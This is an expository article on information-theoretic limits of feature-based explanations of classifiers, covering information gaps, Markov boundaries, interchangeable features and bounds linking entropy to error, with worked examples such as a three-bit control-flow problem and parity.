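# Can a subset of input features keep the label information of the full input? Information-theoretic limits on feature-based explanations

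## What does it mean for part of an input to keep the label information of the whole?

A feature-based explanation of a classifier's output is a subset of the input's features. The system's designer decides how to divide the input into features. For a text, the subset is usually a few highlighted words; for an image, a patch of pixels; and for a loan application, a few of the entries on the form. Readers will assume that the selected features account for the output and that the others matter little or not at all.

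For example, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, fine-tuned a language model to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. For each prediction they extracted a rationale, a set of words selected from the text to explain its classification. One of their two techniques searches for short fragments on which the model still makes the same prediction. On a normalized measure of how well the model keeps its confidence when given only the fragments, this technique scored 0.61, against 0.25 for fragments picked at random. A legal expert read the technique's fragments from ten cases and judged that in seven they neither supported the finding of a violation nor sufficed to infer one. When the model had to predict the court's outcomes from the fragments alone, its F1 score (which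 balances missed cases against false alarms, with 1 as the maximum) fell from 0.77 to 0.58.

These results do not show whether the fragments kept the full text's information about the outcome. The expert may have missed a pattern that was there. The model's confidence relates to its own decision, which may be wrong. The fall in F1 could mean that information was lost, or only that a model trained on whole documents performs poorly on fragments. An answer that does not depend on a particular expert or model requires comparing the best possible predictor of the label from the part with the best possible predictor from the whole. Information theory provides units for measuring the difference.

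### Selectors, masks and predictors

X is the full set of features, and Y is the label, meaning the true class. The classifier's decision is its output, either a class or a distribution over classes, and may differ from the label.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, describe a set-up that many explanation methods share. A selector takes an input and returns a mask, a string with a 1 for each feature to be shown and a 0 for each feature to be hidden. A predictor then predicts the label from the masked input, in which a blank symbol replaces each hidden value. Because the blank is distinct from zero, the predictor can tell a hidden feature from one whose value is zero, and so can recover the entire mask. Training usually adjusts the selector and predictor together to minimize the prediction error plus a penalty for each feature shown.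 According to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), the design dates from 2016 in work on text, where one network proposes a rationale and a second classifies from the rationale alone.

The predictor takes the mask as an input because a value means little without its position. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give the example of a patient's vital signs, where a heart rate of 110 is possible in a healthy person but a temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal. They therefore treat an explanation as a pair of the mask and the selected values.

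The selector may show the same features for every input (a fixed subset) or choose afresh each time (a per-input subset). A clinic deciding which three blood tests to keep ordering wants a fixed subset. A fixed subset would work poorly for film reviews, because the most informative word appears in a different place in each review. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) therefore trains a selector whose choice varies with the input. However, a mask that varies with the input can carry information about the label or the hidden features beyond what the selected values carry, which is known as leakage. Puli and colleagues point out that a fixed subset cannot leak, because a mask that never changes is independent of everything. The definitions below are therefore cleanest for a fixed subset.

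### Uncertainty in bits

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For a label with probabilities p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

The entropy of a label is the average surprise, −log₂ p(y), of its classes, weighted by how often each occurs. The base-2 logarithm gives entropy in bits. A label that is positive or negative with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.469 bits if the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and to zero if the label is certain.

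Suppose that 70 per cent of the reviews in a collection are positive, so that H(Y) is 0.881 bits, and that the only feature is whether the word "superb" occurs. Half the reviews contain it, and 90 per cent of those are positive. The other half are evenly split between positive and negative. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the feature is known. The uncertainty is 0.469 bits for reviews with the word and 1 bit for those without it, so the average is 0.734 bits. Observing a feature never increases uncertainty on average, but a particular observation can. Here, learning that "superb" is absent raises the uncertainty from 0.881 bits to 1 bit.

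Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing X, in this case 0.147 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z), is the further reduction from learning a second feature Z when X is already known. If Z recorded both whether "superb" occurs and whether it is in capitals or lower case, and the case had no bearing on the verdict, I(Y;Z|X) would be zero, even though Z alone would be as informative as X.

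The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to a class that does occur. For a review containing "superb", the right probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent, and the divergence for a reader who overlooks the word and stays at 70 and 30 is 0.168 bits. The order of the arguments matters, since swapping them gives 0.222. For reviews without the word, staying at 70 and 30 gives a divergence of 0.126 bits. The average of 0.168 and 0.126 is 0.147, which is again the mutual information.

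Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers. If a predictor gives the classes probabilities q(y), its loss is −log₂ q(y) when the label is y, and its cross-entropy is the average loss. On the reviews that contain "superb", a predictor that gives the two classes probabilities of 70% and 30% has a cross-entropy of 0.637 bits, which is the entropy of 0.469 plus the divergence of 0.168.

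### The information gap

Let S be a fixed subset, X_S the selected features and X_R the hidden rest. The information gap is the uncertainty about the label given the subset, minus the uncertainty given everything:

H(Y|X_S) − H(Y|X).

The derivation of its other forms takes three steps. A conditional entropy is an average of −log₂ p(y|x) over inputs and labels as they occur together, so the difference between the two entropies is the average of log₂ [p(y|x)/p(y|x_S)]. Next, hold the input x still and average over the label alone. The result is D(p(Y|x)‖p(Y|x_S)), which one can then average over inputs. Lastly, X is nothing but X_S and X_R taken together, so the difference is also, by definition, the conditional mutual information between the label and the hidden features. Hence

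H(Y|X_S) − H(Y|X) = I(Y; X_R | X_S) = average over x of D(p(Y|x)‖p(Y|x_S)).

The left-hand side is the extra uncertainty about the label for someone who sees only the subset. The middle expression is how much that person could still learn about the label from the hidden features. A hidden feature that duplicates a selected one adds nothing, even if it would be informative on its own.

The right-hand side compares, for each input, the label probabilities given the full input with those given only the selected values. Because KL divergence is never negative, the gap cannot be negative, so hiding features never lowers the uncertainty on average. The gap is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree on every input that occurs, in which case S is a sufficient subset for the label. Because the gap is an average over inputs, the measure is weak for explaining single decisions. A gap of 0.01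 bits might be a small loss spread over all inputs or the loss of a whole bit on one input in a hundred.

The identity is standard, though papers have approached it differently. Koller and Sahami (1996) adopted the right-hand expression as a sensible goal for choosing features, without deriving it. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, showed that this expression follows from the usual aim of maximizing the probability of the observed labels, and that it equals the conditional mutual information. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (2019) begins by writing conditional mutual information as the average divergence.

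### What a predictor's loss measures

In practice nobody has the true probabilities p(y|x_S). What one can measure is the cross-entropy of some predictor q that works from the selected features. The sum that held for the reviews with "superb" holds for each value of x_S, and averaging it gives

cross-entropy of q = H(Y|X_S) + average of D(p(Y|x_S)‖q(Y|x_S)).

Splitting the first term with the help of the information gap leaves three parts, as in the derivation by Brown and colleagues:

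cross-entropy of q = H(Y|X) + information gap + misfit of q.

H(Y|X) is noise that no predictor can remove, even with all the features. The gap depends only on which features the subset contains. The misfit depends on how well the predictor uses those features, so a model that is too simple may predict poorly even from a good subset.

In the film-review example, the information gap and the misfit are easy to confuse because either can raise the cross-entropy by the same amount. A predictor whose input includes whether "superb" occurs, but which outputs 70% and 30% every time, has a cross-entropy of 0.881 bits, with no information gap and a misfit of 0.147. A perfect predictor without the word in its input also has a cross-entropy of 0.881 bits, but with a gap of 0.147 and no misfit.

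So a measured loss is an upper bound on H(Y|X_S), apart from sampling error. The bound is exact only when the predictor outputs the true probabilities p(y|x_S), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify as the optimal prediction under cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues rely on the same fact. Their training objective is a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected features and the output being explained, and equals it only if the predictor matches the true conditional distribution. A low loss on fresh data is therefore good evidence that a fixed subset contains the information, but a high loss is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the predictor may be poor. The court-case results are ambiguous in the same way, although F1 is not a loss in bits and the fragments differ from case to case.

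### Three fair bits

A small artificial problem from Puli and colleagues allows exact calculation. The input consists of three independent fair bits, a, b and c, and the label is also a bit. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the label is therefore 1 with probability 0.9. If only c changes, the label is 0 with probability 0.9.

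Whichever bit the label copies is fair, and flipping it one time in ten keeps it fair, so the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability and H(Y) = 1 bit. For each of the eight possible inputs, one label has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so H(Y|X) ≈ 0.469 bits. The full input therefore gives about 0.531 bits of information about the label. Any fixed subset leaves between 0.469 and 1 bit of uncertainty.

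Here c is a control-flow feature, one that determines which other features matter for the label. Puli and colleagues give a medical example in patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, means that cardiac imaging will be informative about the patient's risk of death, whereas a normal level can mean that a chest X-ray is the image to check. An explanation that showed only the relevant image would leave out why it is relevant.

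### The label and the classifier

Everything so far concerns the label and could be computed for a data set on which no classifier had been trained. An explanation of a classifier must also be faithful to the classifier.

If the classifier's decision replaces the label, the same formulas measure how much a subset reveals about what the classifier will output. Puli and colleagues distinguish explanations of the data from explanations of the model in this way, and Chen and colleagues design their selector to explain the model's output. Covert and colleagues show that the two versions coincide when the classifier's output is the true conditional distribution p(Y|x), which they say rarely holds in practice. When it doesn't hold, the two versions can differ greatly, so a claim that a subset is sufficient should specify whether it is sufficient for the label or for the decision. Suppose a classifier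 for the three-bit problem outputs the value of a, which is right 70 per cent of the time. The subset containing only a is sufficient for the decision because it determines that decision completely, but it is not sufficient for the label because b and c also carry information about the label.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The legal expert who assessed the court cases was judging plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use the true labels, because wrong decisions need explaining as much as correct ones, and a test that uses the labels tends to measure what the model should have done. On their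 view, an information gap of zero would not settle whether a subset is a faithful explanation.

The definition has not become much firmer since. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what the model does with the given input, and proves that any two of three established tests of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One of these tests, confusingly called sufficiency, takes the probability the model gives its predicted class on the full text and subtracts the probability it gives that class on the rationale alone. This difference measures a change in confidence about one class on one input, and it can be zero while the information gap is large. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares the probabilities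 of the correct class instead, so its measure depends on the label.

The distinction matters legally in consumer credit. A lender in the United States that rejects an application must send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the rules require those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. A notice that lists a few entries from the application form would be wrong if the model rejected the applicant because of a different entry, even if the listed entries predict default as well as the whole form does.

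## When does a smaller set of features lose nothing, and how much can it lose?

The information gap of a fixed subset, I(Y; X_R | X_S), is also an average over the values of the selected features. For each value, the quantity averaged is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the label and the hidden features and the distribution they would have if they were independent of each other. The average is zero only if every one of these divergences is. This gives the exact condition for losing nothing:

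H(Y|X_S) = H(Y|X) if and only if Y is independent of X_R given X_S.

Mielniczuk (2022), in *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection*, points out that more familiar measures of dependence, such as partial correlation, lack this property. Suppose a patient's temperature is equally likely to be low, normal or high, and the patient is ill unless it is normal. If the readings are coded as −1, 0 and 1, the correlation between temperature and illness is zero, even though temperature completely determines illness. An analyst who dropped temperature because of the zero correlation would lose all the information it gives about illness.

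For a subset to lose nothing, the label must be independent of the hidden features given every value of the selected features that occurs. In the three-bit problem, the label copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, and one label in ten is flipped. For the subset {a, c}, the hidden bit b affects the label only when c = 0, but that is enough to make the gap positive.

The chain rule for mutual information, I(Y;X) = I(Y;X_S) + I(Y;X_R|X_S), limits how large the gap can get. The first term is the label information that the subset keeps, and the second is the gap, the label information that it loses. Neither term can be negative, so the gap lies between zero and I(Y;X), which cannot exceed H(Y).

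### Markov blankets and boundaries

A Markov blanket of the label is a set of features that makes the label independent of all the other features. The term comes from Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, graphs in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. A fixed subset is sufficient for the label exactly when it is a Markov blanket. The full input always qualifies, since it hides nothing. The more useful notion is the Markov boundary, which is a blanket with no smaller blanket inside it. (Mielniczuk and some others use "blanket" for the minimal set.)

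Koller and Sahami (1996) brought the idea into machine learning in *Toward Optimal Feature Selection*. They argued for eliminating any feature that gives little or no information beyond what the remaining features give. This rule covers both features unrelated to the label and features that only repeat others. Their algorithm applies the rule only approximately.

*A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) illustrates the boundary with a small network about lung cancer. The boundary contains two causes of the disease, smoking and genetics, and two effects, coughing and fatigue. It also contains allergy, which neither causes lung cancer nor results from it, because allergy is another cause of coughing. Once a doctor knows that a patient coughs, learning that the patient has an allergy changes the probability of cancer, because the allergy could explain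 the cough.

Nguyen, Duong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* that, under two assumptions, the Markov boundary is the unique smallest set of features that minimizes the conditional entropy H(Y|X_S), and that every larger set containing it reaches the same minimum. The first assumption, causal sufficiency, is that every common cause of two or more variables is itself among the variables. The second, faithfulness, is unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations. It requires the network's arrows to account for every conditional independence in the data, so that none arises from a numerical coincidence.

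Most of the argument needs neither assumption. A boundary is a blanket, so its gap is zero. No gap is negative, so a boundary minimizes the conditional entropy. Adding features cannot raise the conditional entropy, so every set that contains a boundary also reaches the minimum. Conversely, any set that reaches the minimum is a blanket. If we keep removing features from it for as long as the rest is still a blanket, we end with a boundary. If there is only one boundary, the original set must have contained it, so the sufficient fixed subsets are exactly the boundary and the sets that include it.

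The assumptions guarantee that there is only one boundary. Nguyen and colleagues rely here on a theorem by Yu and colleagues, who state that a set has as much information about the label as the boundary only if it is the boundary. That is too strong, because the full input also has as much information. The 2026 version correctly claims uniqueness only among minimal sets.

The three-bit problem violates faithfulness because its network needs an arrow from c to the label, yet c on its own is independent of the label. The boundary is still unique because every combination of values of a, b and c can occur. To see why, suppose that S and T are two sufficient subsets. Changing a feature outside S does not change the label probabilities, and neither does changing a feature outside T. Any feature outside the overlap of S and T lies outside at least one of them, so the probabilities depend only on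 the overlap, which is therefore sufficient. Two different boundaries would then contain a smaller sufficient set, contrary to the definition. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, cite a more general condition, the intersection property, as enough for uniqueness.

### Interchangeable features

Many real inputs fail that test. If a loan application lists both annual and monthly income, most combinations of the two values never occur. Mielniczuk uses such a pair, in which one feature is a one-to-one transformation of the other, to show that the boundary need not be unique. If income is the only thing on the form that bears on default, annual income and monthly income are each a boundary by themselves. Hiding one loses no information about default as long as the other is visible, but hiding both loses all the information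 the form had about it.

By the standard classification, a feature is strongly relevant if it adds information about the label even when all the other features are known. It is weakly relevant if it adds none when all the others are known but some when only a smaller set of them is known, and irrelevant if it adds none whichever others are known. A subset that omits a feature carries no more information about the label than all the remaining features together. Its gap is therefore at least the information that the omitted feature adds to the rest, so every sufficient subset contains every strongly relevant feature. Yu and colleagues prove that under faithfulness the boundary consists of exactly these features. This does not hold with duplicates. Both incomes are only weakly relevant, so an explanation limited to strongly relevant features would show neither.

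Two features can also leave the same uncertainty about the label without being interchangeable. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* calls two feature sets information equivalent if the label is independent of each given the other. The two incomes meet this definition. In the three-bit problem, a and b each leave 0.881 bits of uncertainty, but they are not information equivalent because someone who knows a can still learn more about the label from b.

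Several boundaries can exist even when no feature is an exact copy of another. Statnikov and Aliferis describe a network with three genes, A, B and C, in which {A, C} and {B, C} are both boundaries although neither A nor B determines the other. This can happen if A consists of a useful bit and an irrelevant random bit, and B consists of the same useful bit and a different random bit. Either A or B supplies the useful bit, but neither can be computed from the other.

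Statnikov and Aliferis became interested in this problem because different analyses of the same medical gene data kept producing different sets of genes that seemed to predict a disease equally well. Some researchers attributed this to small samples. When Statnikov and Aliferis simulated a distribution with 72 boundaries, their algorithm recovered all of them. They then generated data that closely resembled real gene measurements. The number of sets that tied for the best prediction fell as the sample grew, but it stayed between 160 and 644 from 4,500 samples upwards. These counts are hard to attribute to small samples alone. They do not establish that there are hundreds of exact boundaries, because sets that tie on held-out data may still differ in information by amounts too small to detect.

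When several boundaries are equivalent, researchers still have to decide what to report. *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* (2026) singles out the variables common to all of them as the most plausible causes, but notes that other causes may lie outside this core. The features common to all boundaries are exactly the strongly relevant ones, and together they need not be sufficient. In the three-gene network, only C is in both boundaries, and keeping only C loses information about the label.

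In a feature-based explanation, "the features that carry the information" may therefore not identify one particular set. A notice to a loan applicant accounts for the label equally well whether it cites annual or monthly income, no matter which figure the classifier used.

### Tasks in which nothing can go

At the other extreme, no proper subset of the features gives any information about the label. This happens when the features are n independent fair bits and the label is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A staircase lamp with several switches works this way, since flipping any switch changes whether the lamp is on.

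If a subset leaves out a bit, that bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the values of all the other bits. Flipping it flips the label, so the label is also 0 or 1 with equal probability. Hence H(Y|X_S) = 1 bit for every proper subset S, while H(Y|X) = 0. This gap is the largest possible for a label with two classes, and showing 99 bits out of 100 is no better for predicting the label than showing none. If noise flips the label one time in ten, H(Y|X) rises to 0.469 bits, but H(Y|X_S) is still 1 bit for every proper subset.

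Parity also shows that a task can be highly compressible even when no small subset of features is sufficient. The parity of the input is a single bit, yet it is a sufficient statistic, meaning a function of the input that makes the label independent of the input once its value is known. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (Xu and Zheng, 2025) shows that replacing data with sufficient statistics preserves mutual information and several related quantities. But a statistic can combine features, while a feature-based explanation can only select some of them.

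Another limit comes from counting. If each of k selected features has m possible values, the subset can take at most m^k values in all, so its entropy is at most k·log₂(m) bits. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. Therefore

I(Y;X_S) ≤ k·log₂(m), and the gap is at least I(Y;X) − k·log₂(m).

Suppose a botanist sorts plants into 1,000 equally common species using yes-or-no traits, and the full list of traits identifies the species with certainty. The species label has 9.97 bits of entropy. Each trait gives at most one bit, so any five traits leave at least 4.97 bits of uncertainty, and a sufficient set needs at least ten.

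The bound matters mainly when there are many classes and each feature has few values. A label with two classes has at most 1 bit of entropy, and a single word from a vocabulary of 50,000 can in principle carry 15.6 bits, so the bound places no useful limit on explanations of whether a film review is positive. A subset can also meet the bound and still contain no information about the label. In the parity problem with 100 bits, this is true of any subset of 99, even though it can carry 99 bits of information.

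### The three-bit problem, subset by subset

The three-bit problem lies between these extremes. The table gives the result for every fixed subset.

| Selected features | Uncertainty left about the label (bits) | Information gap (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 0.531 |
| {a} or {b} | 0.881 | 0.412 |
| {c} | 1 | 0.531 |
| Any two | 0.734 | 0.266 |
| All three | 0.469 | 0 |

If only a is visible, the label equals a with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 in the half of cases where the label copies a and 0.5 in the other half. This leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty about the label. If a and c are visible, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits when c = 1 and 1 bit when c = 0, for an average of 0.734 bits. The pair {a, b} gives the same average, because the uncertainty is 0.469 bits when a and b agree, since it doesn't matter which one the label copies, and 1 bit when they disagree, since the two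 labels are then equally likely.

No proper fixed subset is sufficient. Each of the three bits is strongly relevant, since hiding any one of them loses 0.266 bits of information about the label. The control-flow feature c is the least informative on its own, yet hiding it loses as much information as hiding either of the others. Mielniczuk describes a measure of this effect called interaction information, which is the information two features carry together minus the sum of what each carries separately. It is 0.147 bits for a and c, and 1 bit for the two inputs of a two-bit parity problem. It is negative for duplicated features, because the sum counts the same information twice.

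Choosing two features separately for each input can lose nothing, whereas any fixed pair loses 0.266 bits. If we show c and a when c = 1, and c and b when c = 0, the predictor always receives the bit that the label copies, and c identifies which bit that is. The uncertainty is therefore 0.469 bits, the same as with the full input. The choice of features reveals nothing extra, because it depends only on c, which is always shown.

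*Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) gives the general definition, which is the smallest set of features S for an input x such that p(y|x) = p(y|x_S). In the paper y is the output of a black-box classifier, but the definition works equally well for the true label. If a selector satisfies this equation on every input, nothing is lost. All inputs for which it shows the same features with the same values then have the same label probabilities, p(y|x_S), so a predictor that outputs those probabilities reaches H(Y|X). A selector can also reach H(Y|X) without satisfying the equation, because leakage can lower the measured uncertainty.

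If every combination of values can occur, the fixed boundary is unique, but the subset chosen for a given input may not be. For the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 1, the pair {a, c} satisfies the equation. So does {a, b}, because the label is 1 with probability 0.9 whichever bit it copies, so this pair loses nothing even though it omits the control-flow feature c. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) identifies the failure to select control-flow features as one of two general problems with selectors trained jointly with a predictor.

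Explanations of decisions raise the same difficulty. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) studies a toy classifier that recognizes Cattleya orchids from four yes-or-no features by a majority vote of three decision trees. The paper defines a sufficient reason as a set of feature values that guarantees the decision, but would not if any value were removed. The classifier rejects a plant with no fragrant flowers, no large flowers and no sympodial growth (a pattern in which each new shoot grows from the side of an older one). This rejection has two sufficient reasons with no feature in common: the lack of sympodial growth, and the lack of both fragrant and large flowers.

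### What makes a small subset possible

A small fixed subset can be sufficient only if the hidden features are irrelevant or redundant given the selected ones. A long loan application can be reduced to far fewer entries with little loss if many of them have no bearing on default or repeat the same fact. Film reviews are also fairly redundant, since a critic who calls a film superb will probably praise it in other words too, though those words may still add information about how mixed the verdict is.

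The size of a subset can be measured by its joint entropy instead of its number of features. Bell and Wang, in *A Formalism for Relevance and Its Application in Feature Subset Selection*, propose keeping the information about the label while minimizing joint entropy. Among equally informative subsets, this favours the one whose values take the fewest bits to describe. If two features contain the same information about the label, this criterion would select the one with less random detail.

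Control flow is different because it allows a smaller subset only if the subset can change with the input. In a larger, noiseless version of the three-bit problem, ten control bits give the address of one of 1,024 data bits, and the label copies the data bit at that address. All 1,034 bits are independent and fair. For any input, the ten control bits and the data bit they select determine the label, so 11 features are enough. No fixed subset smaller than the full input is sufficient, because the label copies each data bit for some inputs.

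A decision tree has the same structure. The tree may test hundreds of features, but each input follows one path from the root to a leaf and is tested only on the features along that path. If the label probabilities depend only on the leaf, those features are sufficient for the label on that input. A subset chosen separately for each input therefore needs no more features than the depth of the tree, while a subset fixed for all inputs may need every feature the tree tests.

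### Allowing a small loss

Requiring a gap of exactly zero is strict, and no finite sample can confirm it. Mielniczuk gives a relaxed version of the problem, which is to find the smallest subset whose information about the label is at most ε less than the full input's. Such a subset is approximately sufficient. In the three-bit problem, a tolerance of ε = 0.3 bits permits any pair, and a tolerance of 0.45 bits permits a or b alone. At 0.6 bits even the empty set qualifies, because the full input has only 0.531 bits of information about the label, so a tolerance is hard to interpret without that total.

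The tolerance has to apply to the subset as a whole. Annual and monthly income each add nothing to the other, so if each feature were tested against the full input, neither would show a loss and both would be removed. It is safe to remove features one at a time and measure each loss against the features still present. These losses add up exactly to the final gap, because the uncertainty after one removal is the starting point for the next. If ten removals each lose at most 0.01 bits, the gap is at most 0.1 bits.

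In the 1,034-bit problem, every feature is strictly necessary, but hiding some loses far more label information than hiding others. Hiding one data bit loses about 0.001 bits, because the address selects that bit only one time in 1,024. Hiding one control bit leaves two possible addresses. The data bits at those addresses disagree half the time, which makes both labels equally likely, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. A tolerance of 0.1 bits therefore allows hiding 102 data bits but no control bits. The smallest approximately sufficient fixed subset still has 932 features, whereas 11 are enough to determine the label exactly if the subset can vary by input.

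Even when the average gap is small, the loss can be large on a few inputs. If the average gap is at most ε bits, the label probabilities given the subset diverge by t bits or more from those given the whole input on at most a fraction ε/t of inputs.

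## What does lost information cost in accuracy, and can a subset predict better than the full input?

The information gap is measured in bits, but people usually judge a classifier by how often it is wrong. A predictor makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the most probable class given the available features. Its probability of error is then one minus the probability of that class. The average of this over inputs is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor can reach from those features. In the three-bit problem, one label always has probability 0.9 given all three bits, so the Bayes error of the full input is 0.1.

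### From bits to errors

Conditional entropy does not determine the Bayes error, but it does limit it from both sides. The lower limit comes from Fano's inequality. If a predictor working from the selected features has error rate e, and the label has K classes, then

H(Y|X_S) ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability e. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the intuition. Suppose someone knows the predictor's guess and wants to find the true label. They can first ask whether the guess is right, which is a question with h(e) bits of uncertainty. If it is wrong, K − 1 classes remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Anyone who sees the selected features can work out the guess, so their uncertainty about the label is no greater than this.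 With two classes the last term is zero.

The upper limit is usually named after Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, although Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, also credit two other sources. The Bayes error is at most half the conditional entropy in bits:

Bayes error ≤ ½ H(Y|X_S).

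With two classes of probability p and 1 − p, the best guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). This error rises linearly from 0 to ½ as p goes from 0 to ½. Half the entropy, ½h(p), equals the error at both ends of this range and is concave, so it is never below the error in between. By symmetry, the same holds from ½ to 1, and averaging over inputs gives the bound. Hellman and Raviv extend the bound to more classes by merging two classes into one, applying the bound, and then treating the task of telling the merged pair apart as another two-class problem.

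For the pair {a, b}, the remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.734 bits. Fano's inequality requires h(e) to be at least that large, so the error is at least 0.21. The upper limit on the error of the best guess is 0.37. Its actual error is 0.30, because it is wrong 10% of the time when a and b agree and 50% of the time when they disagree.

| Selected features | Uncertainty left (bits) | Lower limit on error | Bayes error | Upper limit |
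|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None, or {c} | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| {a} or {b} | 0.881 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Any two | 0.734 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.469 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability*, show when the error equals each limit. With two classes, the error equals the lower limit if every input leaves the same uncertainty about the label. This is the case for {a}, where the best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong whatever the value of a. The error equals the upper limit if some inputs determine the label and the rest leave both classes equally likely.

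The lower and upper limits on error can be far apart when there are many classes. In the botanist's problem, with 1,000 equally common species, five yes-or-no traits leave at least 4.97 bits of uncertainty. Fano's inequality then gives an error of at least 40%. The half-entropy bound gives an upper limit of 2.48, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the error, but Sason and Verdú list another upper limit, 1 − 2^(−H) for H in bits, which gives 96.8%. If the traits divide the species into 32 groups of 31 or 32, the botanist can name only one species per group correctly, and the error is 96.8%. For an error near 40%, one species would need a probability of about 60%, with the rest spread thinly over the other 999.

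### Equal accuracy, unequal information

In the table, {a} and {a, b} both allow 70% accuracy, although {a, b} carries 0.147 bits more information about the label. If an evaluator compared the two by accuracy alone, b would appear to add nothing to a.

A subset can match the accuracy of the full input without keeping all its information about the label. In the film-review example, 70% of reviews are positive, so a predictor that sees nothing and always answers "positive" is right 70% of the time. A predictor that knows whether "superb" occurs should answer "positive" when it does. When it does not, both labels are equally likely, so either answer is right half the time. This predictor's overall accuracy is also 70%, so hiding the word removes all the input's information about the label without lowering accuracy.

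A feature can give more information about the label than another and still lead to more errors. Suppose an illness affects half of the patients tested, and one test gives the right answer for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. This test leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty and has an error rate of 20%. A second test shows with certainty whether the patient is ill in 40% of cases and gives no information in the rest. It leaves only 0.6 bits of uncertainty, but its error rate is 30%. Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen, in *On the Potential Inadequacy of Mutual Information for Feature Selection*, point out more generally that the set of features with the most information about the label need not have the lowest probability of misclassification.

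The extra information is useful if the predictor may decline to answer. Hellman and Raviv analyse a rule that rejects an input when the probability of the most likely class is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 60%, a predictor given a and b answers only when they agree, which is half the time, and is right in 90% of those cases. A predictor given only a has 70% confidence every time, so its confidence cannot be used to separate its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. A lender that refers doubtful applications to a human officer would therefore have reason to prefer using both features, even though the two predictors are equally accurate when they must decide every case.

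In the other direction, a gap of zero guarantees that no accuracy is lost, but a small gap can cost more accuracy than its size suggests. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* bounds the increase in error by a square root. For the information gap, the bound comes to

increase in Bayes error ≤ √(1.39 × gap in bits).

A gap of 0.01 bits could thus raise the error by up to 12 percentage points. A simple example produces about half that increase. Given the subset, a binary label has a 50% chance of being 1, and a feature outside the subset moves that probability to either 56% or 44%. Leaving out that feature loses about 0.01 bits and raises the error from 44% to 50%.

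### No selection can help an ideal predictor

The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory about anything computed from data. If Z is computed from the input X, with no other access to the label, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, also prove the matching result for two-class accuracy, that the Bayes error given Z cannot be lower than the Bayes error given X. This holds because anyone who has the full input X can compute Z from it and ignore the rest.

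A masked input and its mask are both computed from X in this sense, so the inequality covers subsets chosen separately for each input. It also covers selectors that leak, because a mask chosen from the input alone can pass on only what the input already contained. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves a version for explanation methods. If a method chooses features without access to the true label, the average log-probability that an ideal predictor gives to the true label is no higher with the chosen features than with all of them. A selector that sees the true label can exceed this limit. In the three-bit problem, showing c and the bit that the label copies gives 90% accuracy, which matches the full input and is the highest possible.

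### Why trained predictors can do better with less

Hiding features can lower a trained predictor's misfit. If the misfit falls by more than the information gap, the predictor predicts better from the subset than from the full input.

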